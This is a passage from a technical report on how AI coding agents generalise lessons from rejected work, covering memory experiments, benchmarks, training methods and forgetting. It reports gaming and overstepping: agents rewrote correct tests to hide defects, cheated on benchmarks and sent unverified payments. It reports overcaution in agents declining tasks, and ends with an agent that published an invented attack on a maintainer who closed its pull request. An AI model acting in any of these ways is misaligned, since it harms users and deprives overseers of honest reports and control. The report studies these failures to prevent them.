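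In the billing case, $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ contains the changes that would make billing use an unapproved outside package. If the note reads "do not add outside packages", the agent in the reporting module is following a note that is too broad, and rewording it would fix the problem. If the note reads "billing must not use outside packages, because auditors examine them" and the agent still avoids the library in reporting, rewording would not help, because the agent is misapplying the note.

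Leaving out one condition can make a note wrong in most cases. Suppose 10% of the project's decisions about packages concern billing, and packages are welcome everywhere else. An agent that follows the longer note exactly would make no mistakes, but with the shorter note it would be wrong in the other 90% of decisions. In a science game described in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a memory recommended heat sources for every task that involved changing a substance's state, including freezing. The agents that learned only from failures often lost conditions in the same way.

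These definitions assume that somebody knows $\operatorname{sc}(H)$. If the maintainer closed the pull request without a comment, at least five lessons are possible, and nobody can tell whether a note is too broad. The definitions also don't cover lessons that are too narrow.

### Notes from users who wanted stricter feedback

Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In each experiment, the agent first had a harmless conversation with a user or did a routine task. It then started a new session with either the transcript or a note it had written, and received a task that the memory should not have affected. The researchers compared its behaviour with that of the same model without memory.

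The experiment most similar to a rejection used messages from people who had been hurt by lenient feedback. One student had got by with vague steps that nobody marked down, until their grades collapsed. Each Claude model wrote ten notes about such messages, and about 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work.

The agents then reviewed 40 sound arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find a flaw in about 1% of them without memory and in 60% with its notes. With notes, the rate was between 46% and 65% for four of the five Claude models, and none had exceeded 4% without memory. In one case, Opus 4.7 with its notes accused a business argument of attacking a straw man, although without memory it had praised the same passage for rejecting a false choice.

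The notes affected other judgements too. All five models gave lower grades to strong answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Opus 4.7 chose the user's poem over a weaker one 24% of the time, down from 55%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. With those notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's poem over a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%.

Scope explains only part of these results. Some of the users had wanted strict feedback on their future work, so an agent could reasonably be strict about a new argument. But nothing they wrote justified reporting flaws that didn't exist. Similarly, if a maintainer complains that an AI code reviewer missed a bug, and the reviewer notes that the team wants harsher reviews, it may start to report more nonexistent problems. Such reports are already the most common fault in the CodeRabbit comments that developers rejected.

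### Permission that spread to other tasks

The second experiment also began with a small rejection. The agent had a routine job, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user told it to stop asking. Each model was tested in 120 sessions, one for each combination of twenty jobs and six phrasings of the user's reply.

On a scale of one to ten, a model rated the stakes at a median of 9 for the 300 simulated test tasks and 2 for the original jobs. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 35% to 81% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks, compared with less than 1% without memory. After one user waived confirmation for deleting some benchmark results, Sonnet 4.6 wrote in a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It later sent about $1.2 million in supplier payments to an unverified account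 in all ten runs with that note, but checked with the user first in all ten runs without it.

A model compared 599 of the notes with the original instructions and judged 93% of them to be broader, by an average of about two levels on a scale from 0 (permission for one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people). In a variant of the experiment, the user said "you should prioritize speed here", but only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

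However, narrower notes were not much safer: the rate of unsafe actions was 79% with notes at level 2 or below and 86% with notes at level 4. Some of the narrower notes were still slightly too broad, since the original instructions had a median of level 1. Even so, a person who approved notes by reading them would have let through many that caused harm.

Transcripts usually led to fewer unsafe actions than notes did, which is some support for storing whole cases. On tasks involving a single decision, the rate of unsafe actions for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was 4 to 20 times higher with notes than with transcripts. But when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either notes or transcripts. Liang and colleagues don't know why transcripts led to so many more unsafe actions on batches.

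### A correct repair in the wrong place

The third experiment is the closest to ordinary programming. In each of ten jobs, the agent found a failing test in a small project. The program was correct and the test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent kept a running note throughout.

The agent then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program was broken. In one, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The agent couldn't edit the program, so it should have left the test failing and reported the problem. The table shows how often the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect.

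| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

All the models except Sonnet 4.6 handled transcripts well, so most of the harm came from turning the experience into a note. The typical note was an instruction to treat the program as correct and fix the test. It left out the evidence that had justified each repair, a record showing that the program's developers had changed its behaviour on purpose.

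The same notes increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. If runs that reached the message limit are counted as honest, Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with notes, while Fable 5 cheated in 18% and 19%. Among only the runs that finished, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%.

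Fable 5 also took few unsafe actions in the permission experiment, about 5% with notes. But it was still vulnerable in the experiment most like a rejection, where it reported flaws in 54% of the sound arguments when given notes about strict feedback. These results don't show that better models will solve the problem by themselves.

The researchers designed these experiments to provoke failures. They chose test tasks outside each memory's scope and loaded the memory automatically. Many real systems instead search for relevant notes and might not have retrieved these. The results therefore don't show how often overgeneralisation happens in practice. None of the conversations involved a person rejecting finished work.

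A rejection usually produces a prohibition, and an overly broad prohibition is harder to notice than an overly broad permission. If an agent stops suggesting useful libraries, it may leave no error for anyone to find, whereas someone will eventually discover a payment that it sent to the wrong account.

### Other measurements from 2026

Several benchmarks test whether assistants apply stored preferences where they don't belong. Most involve chat, but their results suggest that the problem extends beyond Claude models and automatically loaded notes.

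*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions to test whether assistants use personal information when they shouldn't. For example, an assistant that knows its user loves cooking shouldn't mention food when explaining how websites encrypt data. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Systems that retrieved past text directly did less badly than those that summarised it or built a profile of the user. Similarly, transcripts did less harm than notes in most of Liang and colleagues' tests.

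*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy towards the user's stored beliefs. The average failure rate across six models was 19.3% without memory and between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, depending on the memory system. The researchers also built a small filter, MemGate, that adjusts how well each memory matches the current request before the model sees any. With GPT-4o-mini, 27.0% of answers wrongly used memories from another part of the user's life, and the filter cut this to 3.5%. The score on a test of useful memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

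*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a task about scope. In one example, a user who likes concise writing asks for a team report that has to be detailed. Qwen3-8B handled 70.0% of these cases correctly when it could see the whole conversation history, but only 13.3% with the memory system Mem0. Most of that drop did not come from overgeneralisation, since the share of answers that wrongly followed the preference rose only from 24.7% to 27.0%.

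General warnings to the agent helped little. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. The instruction improved performance when memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered it by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" made the average result worse with every memory system tested. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval.

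Agents can also overgeneralise from their own successes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests than before. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the experience with the same amount of other text, the rate was 38%, so the content of the experience caused the increase, not the longer prompt.

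Adding records of refused requests to the store made agents safer but also made them complete fewer harmless tasks. This is the closest result to an agent learning to "propose less". *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, reports a smaller example. A "deadline focus rule" led Gemini 3.8 Flash to decline three of six runs of a task meant to test a different rule, about estimating run times.

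### Training a model on where feedback stops

An early attempt to prevent overgeneralisation adjusted the model's weights. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced C3PO, which trains a model on a single sentence of feedback. The method depends on three kinds of prompt, which the table illustrates using the auditors' requirement.

| Kind of prompt | Billing example | What the model should learn |
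|---|---|---|
| In-scope: the feedback applies | Fix the due dates on invoices | Use the built-in date functions |
| Near-scope: similar, but the feedback doesn't apply | Parse the timestamps in the reporting module | Answer as before |
| Out-of-scope: unrelated | Explain how a sorting algorithm works | Answer as before |

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection. For each in-scope prompt, the model writes an ordinary response and then revises it to follow the feedback. The two responses form a preference pair, with the revision as the preferred one. For the other prompts, C3PO just records the model's ordinary response. Training then minimises a combined loss:

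$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{near}})$$

The first term, the direct preference optimisation loss, moves the model towards the revised responses. The other two terms use the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a recorded response, so they penalise the model for drifting away from its old behaviour. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how heavily each kind of drift counts.

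Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. They measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied and how much its behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply.

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
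| The same, with step-by-step reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Stephan and colleagues report a 30% reduction in overgeneralisation. On this scale, the unwanted change was 0.353 lower than with the feedback in the prompt, a relative reduction of about 70%. The model also followed the feedback somewhat less well where it applied. The extra terms matter because preference training on in-scope prompts alone left even more unwanted change than a prompt did (third row).

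C3PO needs no examples from the user, but GPT-4 has to infer from one sentence when the feedback applies. It could do this for "billing must not use outside packages". For a pull request closed without a comment, it would have to guess, and training would then build that guess into the agent's weights.

Later work on training with written feedback seems to have taken a different direction from C3PO's near-scope training, which seems to have no direct successor. Tayal and colleagues describe a shift from training only on the corrected response to also training on the criticism. Luo and colleagues include the criticism, but their method links a comment to the response that received it, not to the set of situations where the comment applies. Some recent systems instead handle scope outside the model's weights.

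*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections into rules with a scope, conditions and exceptions. A rule stays inactive if a model can't tell what the correction means or how widely it applies. If a rule can be checked automatically, a model writes examples in which an agent follows the rule, breaks it, or is in a situation where it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended labels. The check becomes active only if these labels match the intended ones and the check gives the right result on every example. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes the simpler precaution of keeping corrections out of lasting memory if they matter only to the current task.

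In one benchmark with simulated users and GPT-5.6 Luna, agents using TellOnce violated 34.7% of preferences on new tasks, compared with 73.6% for the best competing system. Scores on the tasks themselves were about the same. This is good evidence that the whole system works, but it can't show how much the examples of situations where a preference doesn't apply contributed.

### Comparing the safeguards

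Recording the condition with the lesson has the most direct evidence, since COUNTERMEM's records did far more harm without their conditions. Liang and colleagues, however, found that narrower notes were nearly as harmful as broad ones. The results probably differ because COUNTERMEM removes records whose conditions don't fit before the agent chooses an action, while the agents in the other study had to apply the limits themselves. If so, a project should have its software enforce the condition wherever it can. For example, the billing note could load only when an agent opens a file in the billing module.

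Liang and colleagues propose several safeguards but didn't test any. Models could learn to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. The surrounding software could ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They also recommend judging any remedy by how agents behave, not only by what their notes say.

A project could check whether a new note is too broad by running an agent on a few near-miss tasks with and without the note, and looking for unwanted differences. C3PO shows that near misses are useful in training, and TellOnce uses them to test its checks, but neither study tested notes about rejected proposals. A handful of runs would catch only large problems, since even ten runs without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

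Waiting for repeated signals, as Bugbot does before it activates a rule, protects against one reviewer's odd decision. But it does little to establish the rule's scope if all the signals come from the same kind of situation. More closures in billing can't show whether a ban on outside packages extends to other modules. A merge in another module is more informative. Suppose the agent thinks the ban is equally likely to cover only billing or the whole project, and the maintainer then merges an outside package in reporting. Using the earlier probabilities, that merge had a 5% chance under a project-wide ban and a 63% chance under a billing-only ban, so the probability that the ban covers only billing rises from 50% to about 93%.

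Repetition can make the problem worse. In the experiment with outdated tests, Sonnet 4.6 hid 52% of the defects after one session of correct repairs and 99% after fifteen. Changing the test was right in every one of those repairs, so further sessions reinforced the lesson without including a case where it didn't apply.

Asking the reviewer how far the objection reaches is probably the most reliable safeguard, because the reviewer may be the only person who knows. Nobody seems to have tested it on rejected proposals. Three questions about near misses would separate the first four lessons that the billing closure could teach:

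| Lesson | Would you accept this library in reporting? | Would you accept a different library in billing? | Would you accept a billing fix with built-in functions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not this library | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not in this module | Yes | No | Yes |
| No new dependencies anywhere | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid changes to billing | Yes | No | No |

"Propose less" doesn't fit the table, because a maintainer with too many pull requests might accept any of the three next month. The project can also use the maintainer's answers as the near-miss tests. If the answer to the first question is yes, the project can give an agent the new note and a reporting task that needs the library, then check whether the agent still proposes the library.

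## Whether lessons last and can be withdrawn

Once a project has decided how widely a lesson applies, the lesson has to last through whatever the agent learns next, but it also has to be removable. For example, if the auditors stop examining billing's packages a year later and the maintainer now welcomes a date library there, the earlier ban on adding one is no longer right.

Written lessons last better than lessons trained into a model's weights, and they are easier to withdraw. A written lesson can stop working in several ways, but people can find it and delete it. Later training can accidentally erase a lesson in the weights, yet removing one on purpose is difficult.

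### Measuring forgetting

Continual learning means acquiring new lessons in sequence without losing old abilities. Suppose a company trains an agent on three kinds of work in turn and tests it on all three after each round. These scores are invented:

| After training on | Billing tasks | Reporting tasks | Login tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 70% | 40% | 35% |
| Reporting | 74% | 65% | 36% |
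| Login | 58% | 61% | 68% |

Forgetting is the drop from a task's best earlier score to its score after later training. If $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after round $i$, and there are $K$ rounds, then

$$F_j = \max_{i<K} R_{i,j} - R_{K,j}$$

The agent has forgotten 16 points of billing (74 − 58) and 4 points of reporting (65 − 61). *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a related measure, backward transfer, which compares the final score on a task with the score just after the agent trained on it. For billing it gives 58 − 70 = −12, which leaves out the four points that billing gained from the reporting round and then lost.

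### Why new training overwrites old behaviour

Researchers have known since 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another can destroy what it learned first. The tasks share the same weights, and training changes them to reduce the loss on the current data, regardless of the effect on older tasks.

Take a model with a single weight $w$. Task A has the loss $(w-1)^2$ and task B has the loss $(w+1)^2$. Training on A sets $w$ to 1. Training on B then moves it to −1, and the loss on A rises from 0 to 4. A model with billions of weights has many settings that would suit both tasks, but the loss for B does not favour them over settings that suit only B.

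One remedy is to mix old examples into the new data, though the set of old examples grows with every round. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps a selection of the model's own confident answers to earlier tasks instead of the original reference answers. Other remedies change how the model trains or which weights it updates.

### Training on the model's own attempts

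Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers supplied by others, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on older benchmarks barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

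The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model afterwards. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, the size of the weight change explained at most 58%.

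Reinforcement learning changes a model less than fine-tuning on examples does because it strengthens acceptable answers the model already gives. Suppose a model fixes 60% of date bugs with a library, 30% with one built-in function and 10% with another, and the maintainer rejects the library but accepts either function. Reinforcement learning tends to preserve the 3-to-1 ratio between the functions, so the model ends up using them for about 75% and 25% of the bugs. If it is instead fine-tuned on examples that all use the rarer function, it ends up using that function nearly 100% of the time. Both models satisfy the maintainer, but the fine-tuned one has changed more than it needed to.

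Rejected examples did not explain how much the models retained. Models trained by reinforcement learning on only correct attempts retained about as much as models that were also penalised for wrong ones. Models trained with a method that penalised wrong answers from a different model forgot about as much as those trained by supervised fine-tuning. These results favour Cursor's practice of collecting fresh decisions on each new version of its model. An archive of an older model's pull requests would probably protect less against forgetting.

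Distance from the original model may not fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that this distance didn't fully predict forgetting when Qwen 2.5 3B, the language model also used in *RL's Razor*, learned to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits, but the model learned the task more slowly.

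### Using the model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a project may have only an example of the desired result, such as the billing fix that the maintainer eventually merged. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn from such examples without training the model to reproduce them. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given the task and the example. Another copy, the student, is given only the task and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities, word by word, towards the teacher's. Cursor's method of inserting a hint and then removing it works on the same principle.

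The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks separately. Before training, it averaged 65.5 on six older benchmarks.

| New task | New-task score before | After supervised fine-tuning: new task / older benchmarks | After self-distillation: new task / older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

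When one model learned all three tasks in sequence, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation but lost each one with supervised fine-tuning as training on the next began. Training with self-distillation took about four times as long. Self-distillation also did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the examples.

### Changing only a few weights

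In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limited which weights could change. They replaced part of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million memory slots, and the model uses only a few of them for each word. To teach it a fact, they updated the 500 slots that it used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text.

After the model had learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, its score on a different set of questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 89% when the researchers trained all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the model. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory slots to already trained models and also reports minimal forgetting. These results are about facts, and a habit such as avoiding outside packages may not fit into a few hundred slots.

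### Where the evidence stood in late 2026

Later results weakened the case for self-distillation as a general remedy. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, which makes it the closest of these methods to learning from review comments. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Self-distillation learned mathematics faster than the reinforcement learning method GRPO, scoring 56.4% compared with 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the untrained model. In a variant whose teacher changed quickly, performance fell to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

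Supervised fine-tuning turned out to harm performance on older tasks less than it had seemed to. In November, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that earlier comparisons had often chosen training settings for the new-task score alone. On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 percentage points but left scores on older tasks 9.27 points higher. The researchers then chose settings for both methods using the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on older tasks.

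| New task | Supervised fine-tuning: gain / loss on older tasks | Self-distillation: gain / loss on older tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

The two methods performed about equally on science and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam and less sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate. These results weaken the self-distillation paper's case more than that of *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings for each method. They may even fit the theory in *RL's Razor*, since smaller steps plausibly leave a model closer to where it began.

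Forgetting therefore looks manageable over a few rounds of training if developers test old abilities when they choose their training settings. Joshi and colleagues found that three well-chosen tests led to the same settings as all nine. But most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and from two to four rounds of training. Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day, and small losses could add up over hundreds of rounds. Composer's regression tests would reveal the loss of a particular lesson only if one of them covered it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model that learned four sets of 500 facts in sequence kept only 31% of its recall of the first set after learning the other three.

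### How notes and rulebooks stop working

A written lesson doesn't change when the agent learns something else, but it can still lose its effect.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found that increasing the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on how often the agent followed a rule in it. The rule was to begin every function with a particular comment. Its position in the file had no detectable effect either. The study covered 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Sonnet 4.6.

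This is reassuring about length, but we can learn little from it about the number of rules, because McMillan scored only one very easy rule. An agent that has to weigh many relevant rules, such as the Microsoft team's 18, faces a harder problem.

Compliance did fall as a session went on. The odds that the agent would obey fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote, although the decline was uneven and depended on the task. If compliance began at 90%, ten more functions at that rate would bring it to about 84%. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, a reminder just before the agent edits the dependency list should work better than a rule it read an hour earlier.

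A lesson can also fail because it contradicts another one. McMillan added a second file that prohibited the kind of comments the first file required, and compliance with the original rule didn't detectably change. Each time the agent added the required comment, it broke the prohibition. In the same way, an agent can keep following an older lesson after a new one contradicts it, and no error message will show that this has happened.

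A third failure is that lessons go out of date, which Copilot's 28-day expiry and citation checks are meant to limit. But the auditors' requirement could end without any change to the code, and a citation check would then miss it.

Finally, a model that rewrites its own notes can erase most of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. In their experiment, an agent worked through tasks in simulated phone and computer apps while a model rewrote all the agent's notes after each step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

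Their remedy is to store lessons as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes additions and corrections, and ordinary software merges them into the list, so one bad rewrite can't wipe out the rest. The software also removes entries with similar meanings. This could be risky for rejections, because "no outside packages in billing" and "no outside packages in reporting" look like duplicates but have different scopes.

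Storing lessons as separate entries may not be enough to make them last. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, an agent that used this system improved on financial questions, then got worse when it moved on to biology.

### Testing lessons over a sequence of tasks

Chen et al. and Ma et al. gave agents a series of tasks in one code project and measured whether earlier work helped with later tasks. They didn't check whether a lesson from the first week still worked fifty weeks later.

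A project could test this with its own history. It would add the lessons from past rejections one at a time, in date order. After each addition, it would rerun a few tasks for every earlier lesson and record the results in a table like the one at the start of this section. The history should include some decisions that reverse earlier ones, because otherwise a system that never dropped a lesson would get a perfect score.

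A method that is good at keeping lessons may be bad at replacing them when they are reversed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods, most of them on the same 8-billion-parameter model in every test. When the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn, an adapted form of self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three. In another test, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Self-distillation had trouble learning the new facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning handled the changes better than the other methods that trained the weights, but it did badly in a separate test with noisy rewards,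 and rewards based on closed pull requests would also be noisy.

### Withdrawing the ban on packages

Suppose the billing project kept its lesson in all four places. Once the maintainer allows outside packages, each copy needs different treatment.

| Where the lesson is | What to do | What may be left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stored case | Mark it as superseded, with the date and a link to the new decision | Notes and summaries that agents based on it |
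| Written rule | Delete or replace it in a pull request | Copies in other instruction files, a matching checklist item, sessions already running |
| Automatic check | Remove the allowlist test and any hook that enforces it | Copies of the check in other build scripts |
| Weights | Restore an earlier model, retrain without the old examples, or train on new ones | The habit, in every version built on the trained model |

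Marking the stored case as withdrawn is better than deleting it. The closure really happened, and without the mark, a later agent that finds the closed pull request by itself could not tell that the decision no longer stands. Finding all the notes derived from the case is much easier if each one links to the original pull request.

The ban's effect on the code is easy to overlook. After a year, billing's date calculations all use built-in functions, and agents tend to copy the code they find. Copilot might also have stored the fact "billing uses the built-in date functions", which would still pass its citation check because it is still true. So the project should probably replace the rule with an explicit permission, such as "billing may use outside packages; the older code avoids them because of an audit requirement that has ended".

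Changing the weights is much harder, and the project probably can't do it if another company owns the model. Restoring an earlier version removes the lesson but also discards everything the model has learned since. Retraining without the old examples is the cleanest solution, but it is expensive, and the company would need to know which examples the model learned the lesson from. Training on newly accepted packages is cheaper, but the model could learn to add packages everywhere.

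A company that expects to withdraw lessons could keep them in a separate part of the model. It can detach a LoRA addition that it hasn't merged into the main weights. With sparse memory, it could save the old contents of the slots it changes, although later lessons may have reused those slots. *In-Cell Learning* kept the released model file identical through all four updates, so discarding the updates should restore the original exactly. But the four sets of facts shared the same space, which would make it hard to remove just one.

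### Removed or only hidden

Unlearning is training meant to remove something a model learned earlier. A model that no longer shows a behaviour may have lost it, or may still have it in a form that a different prompt or a little more training would bring back.

Studies of accidental forgetting give some reason to suspect that a model can keep knowledge it seems to have lost. Supervised fine-tuning on science questions cut one model's average on older benchmarks from 65.5 to 53.4. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the model to match its original self on general-purpose prompts, and the average recovered to 60.2. Those prompts weren't the benchmark questions, so the model had probably kept much of the missing knowledge. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the decline was in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. They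 suggest testing the same ability in both forms, to separate lost knowledge from knowledge the model has trouble expressing.

Neither study involved deliberately removing a lesson. But if knowledge can survive training that seems to have erased it, a few correct answers about packages are weak evidence that the ban is gone.

### Checking that the lesson is gone

Asking the agent whether it still avoids packages in billing would show little, because its answer may not match what it does. A better test is to compare its behaviour with that of an agent that never learned the ban. For a billing task $x$ where a library would be useful, the distance between them should be close to zero:

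$$d_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi_{\text{withdrawn}}(\cdot \mid x),\ \pi_{\text{never taught}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \approx 0$$

This is the change in behaviour $\delta$ from the start of the report, now used to look for leftover habits. Suppose an agent that never learned the ban proposes a library 60% of the time, and a leftover habit would reduce this to 40%. The project would need about 100 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

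The comparison is easy to set up for a note or a rule, because the project can run the same model with and without its saved files. If the model avoids libraries in both runs, the cause is in the code or the weights. The check is even easier to test, because the project can submit a harmless change that adds a package to billing and see whether the build passes.

To check whether a trained model has lost a ban it learned from old rejections, the company needs to compare it with a copy that never saw them, which it may not have. If it has one, it can also briefly train both models on a few of the old rejections. If the model that is supposed to have lost the ban relearns it much faster than the copy learns it, some of the lesson was still there. The company should also vary the prompts, for example by mentioning auditors or asking for a change that is "easy to approve", since a habit that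 stays hidden in ordinary tasks may return when the wording resembles the original training.

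## Who may teach the agent and whom the lesson binds

Tests can show whether an agent has kept a lesson, but not whether anyone should have taught it. Somebody has to decide what a rejection means, which agents must follow the lesson drawn from it, and who can overrule that lesson. In February 2026, an agent decided for itself what a rejection meant, and concluded that it should fight the person who had rejected its work.

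### The closed pull request at Matplotlib

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer who closed the pull request, describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The project required a human in the loop for any new code, and that person had to show they understood the change.

Matplotlib also labels some easy tasks "good first issue" to give new programmers a way into the project. Shambaugh had found a small performance improvement and turned it into one of these tasks, taking longer to write up the issue and measure the benefit than it would have taken to make the change.

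An agent using the account crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, then submitted the change as pull request 31132. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with very little supervision. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the issue was for human newcomers.

Willison (2026) records that the agent replied in the thread with a link to a blog post and the advice "Judge the code, not the coder". The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, used personal information from around the internet, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed four things it had learned. One was that some contributors block AI submissions regardless of technical merit, and another was "Fight back".

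Shambaugh answered in the thread that the closure followed the project's policy, and that a contributor who disagreed should start by asking for an explanation. The agent then apologised in a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). The post listed new lessons that were almost the opposite of the first list: maintainers have good reasons for setting limits, such as the work of reviewing and the needs of the community, and an agent that thinks a decision is wrong should ask for clarification. The web addresses of the attack and the apology both carry the date 11 February. Afterwards the agent kept submitting changes to other projects.

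### What is known about the operator

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described setting up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually gave replies like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running for six days after the attack. The operator's apology, which The Decoder quotes, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

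Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh puts the probability at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence for the first explanation is Shambaugh's finding that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly have done this alone, but noted that a person could also easily have prompted it.

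### The lesson the closure supported

Unlike most rejections, this one came with a clear reason. It was based on a policy, so improving the code would not have changed the outcome.

| Possible lesson | Does the closure support it? |
|---|---|
| Leave Matplotlib's "good first issue" tasks to newcomers | Yes, this was the stated reason |
| Read a project's contribution policy before writing code | Yes, and it is useful in any project |
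| The performance change was faulty | No, the maintainers hadn't rejected it for that |
| Matplotlib's maintainers are prejudiced | No, the policy explains the closure |
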